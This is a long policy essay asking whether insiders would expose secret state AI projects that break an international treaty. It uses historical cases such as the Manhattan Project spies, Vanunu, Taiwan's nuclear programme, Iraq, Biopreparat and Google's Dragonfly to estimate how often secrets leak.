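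*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes the more aggressive step of running sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join. Researchers who knew about these stings would have reason to distrust genuine recruiters and to report an approach in case it was a test. A covert project that approached 600 people to hire 300 would leave 300 who had turned it down. They would not be on the payroll and might know little beyond the offer, but they would be much freer to talk than the people who accepted.

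### Researchers who go quiet

Outsiders may learn something even if no insider talks, because people who join a secret project tend to stop publishing and speaking at conferences. We don't know how often observers would notice, so the rates here are illustrative. Suppose that 50 known researchers join a project and stop appearing in public, and that observers have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each absence. The chance that they miss all 50 is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, so the chance that they notice at least one is about 92 per cent.

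That figure is much less impressive once false alarms are counted. Researchers also stop publishing because they retire, fall ill, start a company or join an employer that doesn't publish. If 10 per cent of a visible pool of 5,000 do so each year, and observers also notice 5 per cent of those 500 people, they will have about 25 names in an ordinary year. A covert project would add two or three. Only about one name in eleven would be a real lead, and the longer list would not in itself be suspicious, because a count that averages 25 often varies by five in either direction. The observers would very likely have a participant's name on their list but would not know which one it was. If one large company stopped crediting its researchers, that could add far more names than the project did.

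The method works better on a short list of people who are hard to replace. David Luan guesses, for example, that fewer than 150 people could lead a frontier training run. At the same 10 per cent rate, about 15 of 150 would go quiet in an ordinary year, give or take four. If a government took 20 of the 150 for a secret project, the total would rise to about 33, and an intelligence agency could investigate each one. This assumes that the agency follows all 150 closely, which would be impractical for 5,000.

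Hardware security researchers are just as scarce, and a violator would probably need them to defeat monitoring devices in a data centre. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has between 100 and 200 such researchers, counting graduate students, and that perhaps a handful of groups do very good work on attacking hardware. Those groups all know one another, so colleagues might wonder about a researcher's absence long before an intelligence agency did.

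An absence is still only a lead, and to expose a violation someone has to find out where the person went. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests interviewing researchers and people close to them, and looking for signs of hiring in financial records. Such leads are most useful when combined with physical evidence. Twenty missing specialists, for example, would be a stronger sign of a violation if a large shipment of chips had disappeared in the same year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, finds that observers cannot rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with full confidence, even one with the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It recommends whistleblower programmes to complement other detection methods.

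A government that expected foreign observers to keep such lists could let its researchers stay visible by teaching one day a week and putting their names on papers that colleagues had mostly written. The project would lose some of its best people's time. This would also create new witnesses, since students and co-authors would know how rarely the researchers were present.

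## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had hundreds of times as many insiders as a covert AI project would need, but the American public learned its purpose only in August 1945, when an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. By then the Soviet government had known about the work for years.

Far more people worked on the Manhattan Project than the nearly 129,000 it employed at its peak. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his numbers from a once-secret personnel report. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, but they had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. He estimates that some 485,000 people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. Turnover among construction workers averaged 20 per cent a month at Hanford in Washington State,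 where the project made plutonium, and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where it enriched uranium.

By August 1945, roughly 360,000 workers had left, counting anyone who joined twice as two people. At Hanford, those who resigned mostly gave ordinary reasons such as illness, a move or another job. Movement between employers, one of the four premises of the claim about AI, did not expose this secret, because few of those who left knew it.

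### What the workers knew

According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, an article on why people joined, only project officials and top scientists knew the project's true aim. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, the interviewer said only that it was secret. Wellerstein's reading of the records is that Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand contractor employees at most, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the project's peak workforce. This suggests that the earlier guess that one worker in a hundred understood the purpose is about right, although some laboratory staff were not scientists and some scientists elsewhere also knew.

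Security was tightest around the people who knew most. According to AI Frontiers, scientists at Los Alamos and their families lived in government housing on a fenced site that appeared on no map. The authorities monitored communication with the outside world. Staff could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues and had to report any contact with people outside their usual circle. Undercover agents also kept watch. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes an official history that describes agents posing as electricians, exterminators and gamblers, and one who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

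Classified information still reached unauthorised people in over 1,500 cases, according to the same history, as summarised in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Most seem to have been accidental. Investigators even looked into Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. For 485,000 workers, 1,500 cases is about three per thousand, counting only those that investigators found. The rate of loose talk was therefore far higher than the disclosure rates in the previous section, but hardly any of the talk revealed the project's purpose.

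The censors could not stop every leak. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed an article by John Raper, a reporter who had stumbled on Los Alamos while on holiday. *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* reproduces a passage in which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled that a network radio programme had also discussed the possibility of an atomic explosion, because the newsreader had delivered his script from a small station that had apparently not checked it. As far as Groves could find out, none of these lapses attracted particular interest. Wellerstein writes in History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* that it was something of an "open secret" in Washington that the Army was working on an atomic super-weapon. The people who heard this gossip had no reason to expose the project and, in wartime,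 good reasons to keep quiet.

Groves worried a great deal that Congress might cut off his huge budget or investigate him after the war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on Wellerstein's later work, argues that this concern may have diverted effort from catching Soviet spies. The security system was meant to keep the project secret from the Axis powers, wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, and American politicians and the public, and it failed only against the Soviet Union.

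### Flyorov and the silent journals

American physicists began restricting what they published before the government had a bomb project. In the spring of 1939, leading American and British physicists agreed not to publish work on nuclear fission, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, reproduced by Atomic Archive. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and publication continued for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals printed, mainly because of papers on uranium.

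In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. After the German invasion he trained as an air force engineer, but he kept urging a return to nuclear research, without persuading his colleagues. He then noticed that American journals were carrying no new papers on nuclear physics, a field he knew well. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

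He was right, although his only evidence was the absence of published work on fission. As a specialist, he knew how much to expect. It also helped that the whole field had gone quiet, which is much easier to notice than the disappearance of twenty people from a field that keeps publishing. But he could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got. The project was still mostly on paper in 1942, and the physicists had begun withholding their work before there was any project. An observer who drew the same conclusion in 1940 would have mistaken a precaution for a weapons programme.

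Historians cannot show that Flerov's letter changed Soviet policy. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet intelligence also already had better evidence. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway says that a secret British study reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before the letter. The study, known as the MAUD report, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and the British had shared it with American scientists. John Cairncross, a British agent of the Soviet Union, almost certainly leaked it to Moscow.

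The Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that material this good might be a trap. In September 1942, after separate intelligence about German work on a bomb, Stalin ordered a small research project. Officials consulted several scientists about the decision without telling them what the spies had found. Flyorov's inference and the stolen report were independent and supported the same conclusion, so each could have made the other more credible, but secrecy inside the Soviet government made it difficult to compare them. In 1943, the authorities moved Flyorov from the war effort to nuclear research.

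Not every physicist in the field reasoned as Flyorov did. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear work, was in British captivity when he heard the news of Hiroshima, and he at first doubted that the weapon was an atomic bomb.

### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

The most important disclosures came from two physicists who chose to help the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled Nazi Germany for England. He offered information to a German Communist Party contact while working on British nuclear research, and kept spying after he moved to the American project. Theodore Hall, an American communist, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, at age 19. Both acted mainly from political conviction. Fuchs later took money, but said he did so to prove his loyalty.

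Hall said he wanted the Soviet Union to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference, a motive that in one respect resembles a treaty whistleblower's. In 1995 he said he had originally meant only to reveal that the United States was developing the weapon. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* casts doubt on this, because in 1944 he also said Moscow ought to follow the progress of the experiments. He went on to supply technical information, including methods of separating uranium isotopes.

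Fuchs gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet intelligence received the design separately from two spies, which made it easier to believe that the FBI had not planted it. In all, spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Just before Stalin met President Truman at Potsdam in July 1945, he apparently also received a report that a test of the plutonium bomb was imminent. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him there that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force.

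Stalin knew about the American project but did not try to match it until after Hiroshima. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet effort involved about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. Stalin made the Soviet project the state's highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and nearly four years after the MAUD report arrived. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival for most of that time, so a treaty partner at peace might respond much faster. Still, the delay shows that a government can have accurate reports of a secret programme and underestimate it.

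American officials did not realise how much information spies had taken. Aftergood notes that the official history, written in 1944, claimed that quick action had prevented any substantial loss of information. Decrypted Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs only in 1949. The cables also identified Hall, but the government could not use them in court without revealing that it could read Soviet messages, and his role became public only in 1995. A state that cheats on an AI treaty could likewise believe its secret was safe long after a rival had discovered it.

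Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees, although a disproportionate number were senior. If Los Alamos had 2,000 staff, Fuchs and Hall alone made up about one in a thousand of them. If each member of a 300-person AI project had the same chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would be about 26 per cent, which is high enough to worry a violator but too low for a treaty partner to rely on.

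These disclosures count as exposure, since they reached a rival state, but they also transferred the technology. Holloway estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1951 or 1952 instead of 1949. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether the espionage saved any time, since Soviet scientists checked everything they received, but he accepts that it removed a great deal of uncertainty.

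Espionage could do even more harm under an AI agreement. The Soviet Union had the bomb design in 1945 but needed uranium, reactors and four more years to build a bomb. A trained AI model's weights, the numbers that let it run, are stored in a file that AI Frontiers describes as trivial to copy for anyone with unrestricted access. A spy sent to find out whether a prohibited model exists might bring back the model itself, and a rival with enough chips could then run it. Spying can also make an agreement less likely. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that the 1946 discovery of Alan Nunn May, who had spied on the project's work in Canada, may have reduced the chances of international control of nuclear weapons. A treaty body would avoid most of this harm if it received only the fact of a violation and enough detail to check it.

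### Rotblat leaves without telling anyone

Joseph Rotblat, whose later proposal for citizens' reporting began this discussion, had the motive that societal verification relies on. He joined the project because he feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and he left Los Alamos before Christmas. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

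According to an interview summary held by Digital Commonwealth, the authorities nearly blocked Rotblat's departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. In an article quoted in *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog, he recalls that security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of being a spy. His belongings disappeared on the train home. He first explained his decision publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

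His experience shows that a resignation is not necessarily a disclosure. The people who object most strongly to secret work may leave quietly, particularly if speaking out would help an enemy in wartime. If a scientist left without explanation, his colleagues may not have realized that he was protesting.

### How far the comparison goes

Rotblat had no treaty violation to report because no treaty existed. Even an insider who understood the whole Manhattan Project would have known only that a secret weapon was being built, and there was no international body to tell. Congress was not a safe alternative, since most of its members were not supposed to know about the project. A worker who went to the press risked prosecution and could expect the censors to intervene. A working AI treaty would give insiders a clear rule to point to and perhaps a protected channel for reports, both of which should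 make reporting more likely.

Wartime loyalty also kept people quiet. According to FAS's account of the official history, secrecy relied less on punishment than on patriotism, loyalty to the troops and the hope of surprising the enemy. Officials did not expect this restraint to last, and they published the Smyth Report on 11 August 1945 partly to prevent uncontrolled disclosures by journalists and tens of thousands of former employees. A covert AI project in peacetime could not count on the same loyalty, though a government might try to create it by presenting the project as a race for national survival.

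The Soviet Union, however, had an advantage that no party to an AI treaty is likely to have. Its ideology had educated followers all over the world, including some of the physicists the project most needed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that nationalism, money or a belief in open software might motivate AI researchers to spy, but it is hard to know whether any of these would produce another spy like Fuchs.

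By 1951 the Soviet bomb project involved over 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction, which made it comparable in size to the American one. Yet the United States had very little information about its progress in the late 1940s, according to Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. American officials learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, from a new long-range detection system, and Holloway writes that the test might have stayed secret without it.

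## Insiders and secret weapons programmes in Israel, Taiwan, Iraq and the Soviet Union

Insiders helped expose four later weapons programmes, each after it had run for ten to twenty years. Outsiders already suspected all four but usually could not prove much. The headcounts below are rough and include many people who did not know the full purpose of the work.

| Programme | People employed | Years before main disclosure | Main insiders | Whom they told | What followed |
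|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, nuclear | About 2,700 at Dimona, some 150 with access to the weapons plant | About 20 | Mordechai Vanunu, technician | A British newspaper | No change of policy |
| Taiwan, nuclear | Over 1,100 at the nuclear institute in 1985 | About 20 | Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director | The CIA | Washington forced the programme to close |
| Iraq, nuclear | Thousands | About 10 | An engineer; later Hussein Kamel, a minister | American officials; UN inspectors | Inspectors dismantled it after a war |
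| Soviet Union, biological | 30,000 or more in Biopreparat | About 15 | Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, senior managers | British and American intelligence | Private pressure, then a partial admission |

### Israel and a newspaper source

Mordechai Vanunu worked for nearly ten years in Machon 2, an underground plant at the Dimona nuclear centre in the Negev desert. According to Amnesty International UK, he processed plutonium for bombs and became alarmed when the plant began using lithium-6, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs. He smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs, although security staff had grown concerned about his contacts with Arab students. In 1985 he and 180 colleagues lost their jobs in a round of cuts. He travelled to Australia, where he met Peter Hounam, a *Sunday Times* reporter.

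The newspaper checked Vanunu's story over four weeks of questioning, according to *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986). Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, studied the photographs and a transcript. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, interviewed Vanunu to look for scientific errors. The flow rates Vanunu gave for the plant matched an output of 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. The scientists concluded that Israel had built between 100 and 200 weapons, about ten times the previous estimate.

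This checking took time, and Vanunu had no protection while it went on. Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, a first-hand account, describes him growing tired of his minders and upset that the paper had delayed publication to seek more confirmation. He began walking alone in London and met a woman who said she was an American tourist but worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. On 30 September 1986 she took him to Rome, where Israeli agents drugged and kidnapped him. The article appeared five days later. Jewish Currents' *The Nuclear Whistle-Blower* records that he spent 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement, and that the authorities have often rearrested him since 2004 for breaking restrictions on his speech and movement. A treaty body would have to check reports just as carefully, so it would need to get an informant to safety first.

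Few people were surprised that Israel had the bomb. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a survey in which only 4 per cent of respondents believed that the country had no nuclear weapons. Vanunu revealed the scale of the programme and provided evidence that experts could test. Foreign governments raised their estimates of the stockpile, but Israel refused to comment on his evidence and kept its weapons. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, so Vanunu had not exposed a violation of it. The United States, Israel's main ally, also had little interest in punishing it. The case shows that one technician can prove the existence of a secret plant, but it is weak evidence of how states would respond to proof that a treaty partner had cheated.

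Vanunu's case also gives a rough disclosure rate. If about 150 people had access to Machon 2 for 20 years, one person went public in 3,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a covert AI project of 300 people would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure within two years. The figure is probably too high, because it comes from a case that is famous for its disclosure. It could instead be too low if any of Vanunu's colleagues quietly informed a foreign government.

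### Taiwan and a source inside the institute

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It wanted to be able to build weapons within a few months of deciding to do so, but did not plan to keep a stockpile. Most of the research took place at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which was officially civilian but shared a security perimeter with a military research institute. The energy institute had over 1,100 staff by 1985, according to FAS's *Nuclear Weapons*.

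The people doing the work knew its purpose despite the cover story. Chang Hsien-yi, who became the institute's deputy director, told CNN that the students Taiwan sent to the United States all knew they were there to learn skills for weapons development, although nobody put this in writing. One senior adviser, Wu Ta-you, opposed the programme from within in the late 1960s but failed to slow it.

American officials were also suspicious. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified documents to describe three years of confrontations with Taiwan. In 1976, the United States had what it considered conclusive evidence that Taiwan was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Taiwan promised to stop. In January 1977, a visit by American experts and an IAEA inspector raised new questions. According to the Carnegie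 Endowment (2007), Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond, through which fuel might have been removed. In 1978, American visitors found signs of secret uranium enrichment, and Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, repeated the promise.

Some of this information came from human sources. The National Security Archive reports that West German diplomats and members of Taiwan's own elite were willing to pass on significant intelligence about its nuclear plans. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* concludes that Chang, who is often assumed to have been the CIA's source at the time, did not spy for the United States in the 1970s, and that the United States probably had at least one other spy. The programme survived each confrontation despite these sources. In 1985 a powerful general, Hau Pei-tsun,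 ordered the institute to develop the ability to produce weapons within three to six months, the longest the military thought it could resist a Chinese attack.

The CIA took about fifteen years to recruit Chang. He recalls in Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that he turned down an invitation to lunch in 1969 or 1970, when he was studying at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. He learned years later that the caller was from the CIA. He agreed to talk during another visit to the United States in 1980, passed a lie-detector test and became a regular informant in 1984. By then he feared that a Taiwanese bomb would provoke a war with China, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 strengthened his resolve. Every few months he met a CIA officer in safe houses around Taipei, where he answered questions, confirmed other intelligence and handed over photographs of documents.

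In January 1988, the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. American officials believed his information was specific enough for Taiwan to identify him, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). Societal verification generally has this problem, because the details that make a report credible also narrow down who could have written it.

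American specialists then inspected the programme. Burr describes the discovery of a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material. The Institute for Science and International Security describes a relatively large plutonium separation plant under construction, which 50 trucks later filled with concrete. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. It shut the reactor, and most of the dismantling took less than a year. David Albright, a proliferation expert who co-wrote the institute's study, told CNN that Chang had given Washington evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny.

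Chang's success depended on who received his information. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and for reactor fuel, and Chiang had complained in the 1970s that Washington treated Taiwan in a way few other countries would tolerate. The United States could send inspectors there almost at will, which neither it nor China could do in the other's territory. If a Chinese engineer gave Washington equally good evidence about a covert AI project, it would know of the violation but have much less power to end it.

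Taiwan issued an arrest warrant for Chang, which expired in 2000, and he has never returned. Some Taiwanese still call him a traitor. But he and his family remained free, largely because he reported in secret to a government that could get them out.

### Iraq, where inspectors missed the programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium instead. Thousands of people worked on the programme, some of them in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. When American-led forces began bombing Iraq in January 1991, their target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

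Baker attributes the failure partly to the inspection rules. Their negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any secret facilities, but the agencies did not do so in Iraq. None of the thousands of employees had given a foreign government or the IAEA enough information to stop the work in time, either. When Joseph Rotblat chose Iraq as his test case for citizens' reporting in 1993, insiders there had recently kept a very large secret for about a decade. An Iraqi who considered informing had to fear for his whole family, and no treaty protected him.

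Insiders became useful after Iraq lost the war. In the spring of 1991, an engineer who had defected told American officials about large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. The ceasefire in principle let inspectors go wherever they wanted. In June, a team tried to stop a convoy carrying the equipment away from a site near Fallujah, and Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the following month. That September, inspectors in Baghdad seized documents that included bomb-design work and the programme's personnel records. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi officials held them in a car park for four days.

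The most senior defector was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes and drove to Jordan in August 1995. UN inspectors had already caught Iraq lying about biological weapons by tracing tonnes of imported bacterial growth medium that it could not account for. After Kamel left, the government tried to blame him for hiding the evidence and led inspectors to a chicken farm he owned, where crates held more than half a million pages of documents. It also admitted to filling bombs and missiles with biological agents. His departure may have revealed more than his testimony did, by pushing the government to disclose secrets it feared he might reveal. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon and was killed within days.

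Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 war. This was broadly true, but Western governments gave it little weight, even though they readily quoted what he had said about the weapons themselves.

American intelligence agencies believed a much less reliable witness, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted factories where Iraq was making biological weapons. The Germans passed on almost 100 reports of his claims but would not let American agencies question him, and only one American official met him before the 2003 war. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks took. His story still became the main support for the American judgement that Iraq was making biological weapons, and Secretary of State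 Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

Powell told the Council that he had four human sources for the mobile factories. Besides Janabi, they included a defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator, but the warning had not reached the people who prepared the speech. The United States invaded Iraq the next month and found no such factories. In 2011 Janabi admitted that he had made up the story to bring down Saddam Hussein.

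The false testimony was one of several causes of the war, and it shows how much harm an unchecked report can do. Asylum, which some proposed AI treaties also offer, attracts people who invent stories as well as people who need protection. Several reports may all be false, especially when the informants share a motive. UN inspectors were back in Iraq by late 2002 and could have continued checking sites. This suggests that under an AI treaty, an insider's report should usually lead to an inspection before any penalty. That rule is hard to follow if the accused state refuses to admit inspectors, because it may refuse whether or not the report is true.

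### Biopreparat and the Biological Weapons Convention

Of the four cases, only the Soviet biological programme involved a superpower breaking an arms agreement on a massive scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to administer it, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for vaccines and other biological products. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director in the late 1980s, later said that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole programme, including the military's own laboratories, employed about 60,000.

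Secrecy at Biopreparat relied heavily on cover stories. Junior employees could believe they were working on vaccines or pesticides, since some of its institutes did make civilian products. People who learned more were told the work was defensive. Alibek, who knew what it was for, said he had believed the United States was running a similar programme. An engineer who thinks the other side is already cheating on an AI treaty may likewise see a violation at home as self-defence and feel no duty to report it.

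Western governments had grounds for suspicion long before anyone defected. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suggested that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute continued until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Many of those who knew about the laboratory had seen their neighbours die, yet outsiders learned little about the wider programme for ten years after the leak.

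In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He described a programme much larger than Western analysts had imagined, including work on plague. The British and American governments raised this privately with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev instead of publishing it, partly to avoid weakening him while they were negotiating over the future of Europe.

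British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw large fermenters and chambers suitable for testing explosive devices, but their hosts, who included Alibek, had an innocent explanation for everything. That December Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to former American biological weapons sites and became convinced that the United States had given up its programme. He resigned soon afterwards and left for the United States in 1992, where he gave American intelligence a much fuller account of the Soviet programme than the experts had got from their visit.

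Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but their disclosures did not establish whether Russia had ended it. Yeltsin banned offensive biological work in April 1992, and in September Russia agreed to allow visits to non-military sites. Attempts to extend the visits to military laboratories failed, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection body that could have demanded access. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, and the United States continued to doubt that Russia had complied.

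Dividing by headcount, as for Israel, gives a very different result. With 30,000 people over 15 years, Pasechnik's defection gives a yearly rate of about two in a million per person, which is lower than even Grimes's minimum estimate and 150 times lower than the rate for Machon 2. The true figure is somewhat higher, because Biopreparat reached that headcount only at its peak. Soviet repression may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from counting thousands of laboratory assistants and maintenance workers who could not have known that their institute was developing weapons rather than vaccines.

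### Which of these programmes looks most like AI

Biopreparat may be a better guide to covert AI work than any of the nuclear programmes. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes special equipment with few innocent uses and can leave traces that inspectors recognise. Baker notes that enrichment scatters distinctive particles, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. In a biological programme, the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The visitors of January 1991 walked through Biopreparat's buildings but could not prove what their hosts had used them for.

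Much AI research is dual-use in the same way, since the same chips and staff can produce a permitted model or a prohibited one. This makes people who know the purpose more valuable as sources, but it also makes their claims harder for outsiders to confirm. The resemblance is weaker for a very large training run, which is closer to a reactor because it needs a data centre and a lot of electricity.

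Most of the people who exposed these programmes held senior posts. Pasechnik ran an institute, Alibek and Chang were deputy directors, and Kamel was a minister. Vanunu was a technician, but he handled the material himself and could explain the process. Senior people understand the whole project, which compartmentalisation is meant to prevent for everyone else. Governments also vet them most carefully and reward them best. A covert AI project could not easily do without such people, even if it dispensed with most of its engineers.

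Foreign travel was almost as important. Pasechnik was in Paris and Vanunu in Australia when they found someone to tell, the CIA recruited Chang in the United States, and Alibek changed his mind after seeing American sites. China's limits on travel by some AI researchers would remove many such opportunities. The United States could impose similar limits on people who worked on a secret project. Informants could also communicate remotely, but that is easier to monitor and gives them no way to escape with their families.

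### How inspectors learned of secret sites

Inspectors have depended heavily on other governments to tell them where to look. Baker examined the four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers it received after the Gulf War, rather than its ordinary procedures.

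These procedures sometimes caught other violations. The first inspections of North Korea under its safeguards agreement showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. But inspectors usually needed someone else to tell them where to look. A national agency could do that. Other governments might dismiss its claim as biased or invented, but the IAEA's samples and measurements could then give the claim international credibility. Such tips can come late. Western agencies told the IAEA about a secret reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it.

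It is unclear from the tips how often insiders were responsible, because agencies seldom reveal their sources. A report on a hidden plant might have begun with a recruited engineer, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph. In the best-known public disclosure, an Iranian dissident group is usually credited with revealing two secret Iranian sites in 2002, but Baker cites analysts who argue that American intelligence had told the IAEA first. If so, the dissidents informed the public but did not expose the sites in the sense that matters for a treaty, because the IAEA already knew about them.

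Baker and colleagues also note the IAEA's reliance on national agencies, and would leave espionage to states under an AI agreement. An international agency with its own spies would create new intelligence risks for its members. Countries without strong intelligence services could rely on rivals to watch each other. A smaller party to a US–Chinese agreement, for example, might trust the United States to look for Chinese cheating and China to look for American cheating. This would work less well if the two powers kept their findings to themselves, as Britain and the United States did for a time with Pasechnik's information.

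### The programmes that nobody exposed

These four programmes are a biased sample, as Grimes's three secrets are, because somebody eventually exposed them all. If many other programmes stayed secret, the cases of Vanunu, Chang and Pasechnik make it seem much more likely than it is that someone will talk.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes are missing from the record. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, both of which require other countries to know about the weapons. New leaders also often reveal what their predecessors hid. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and announced this in 1993. Outsiders had long suspected the programme, but the government provided the full account. Yugoslavia's and Brazil's programmes also became better known after political change.

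These cases make the sample less biased, but they also weaken the evidence that insiders expose secret programmes. South Africa's programme employed hundreds of people over nearly two decades, and none of them publicly exposed the finished bombs before the president did. A study of defectors alone would leave out this example of employees keeping a secret, which a study of all known programmes would include.

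The missing cases are likely to be a bigger problem for AI. Nuclear weapons deter other countries only if those countries know about them. A government could use a prohibited AI model in secret for years to find weaknesses in foreign computer systems, design weapons or speed up its own research, and would gain little by announcing it. A new leader might reveal the model, but would have to give up a working advantage.

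## Secret work inside American AI companies, from Project Dragonfly to the incidents of 2026

An employee who exposes secret work at an American technology company usually risks a career and a good deal of money. Vanunu spent 18 years in prison, and an Iraqi engineer had to fear for his whole family. By comparison, American companies should be among the easier places for an insider to speak. Google's Project Dragonfly, a search engine designed to satisfy Chinese censors, allows a rough test of this because reporters found out when the work began and how many people knew about it.

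### Project Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search service in China from 2006 until it withdrew the service in 2010. In 2016 a few executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began to plan a return, and engineers joined them in early 2017. Their app would block terms such as "human rights" and "student protest" and link each user's searches to a phone number. Gallagher (2018), who had covered the project for the American news site The Intercept, wrote in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* that about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees, or 0.35 per cent, had worked on it.

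Four people who worked on Dragonfly described its secrecy in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). Leaders often discussed the project only by word of mouth and took no notes at high-level meetings. Managers warned some staff that they could lose their jobs if they mentioned it to colleagues who weren't working on it. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, kept the teams apart and discouraged them from communicating except through his staff, even about technical problems.

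Staff also had orders not to discuss the project with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had pushed for the withdrawal in 2010. Brin later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly. If that is true, an inspector who interviewed him in early 2018 would have heard a sincere denial from one of the company's most senior people. Inspectors under an AI treaty would therefore need to interview engineers as well as directors.

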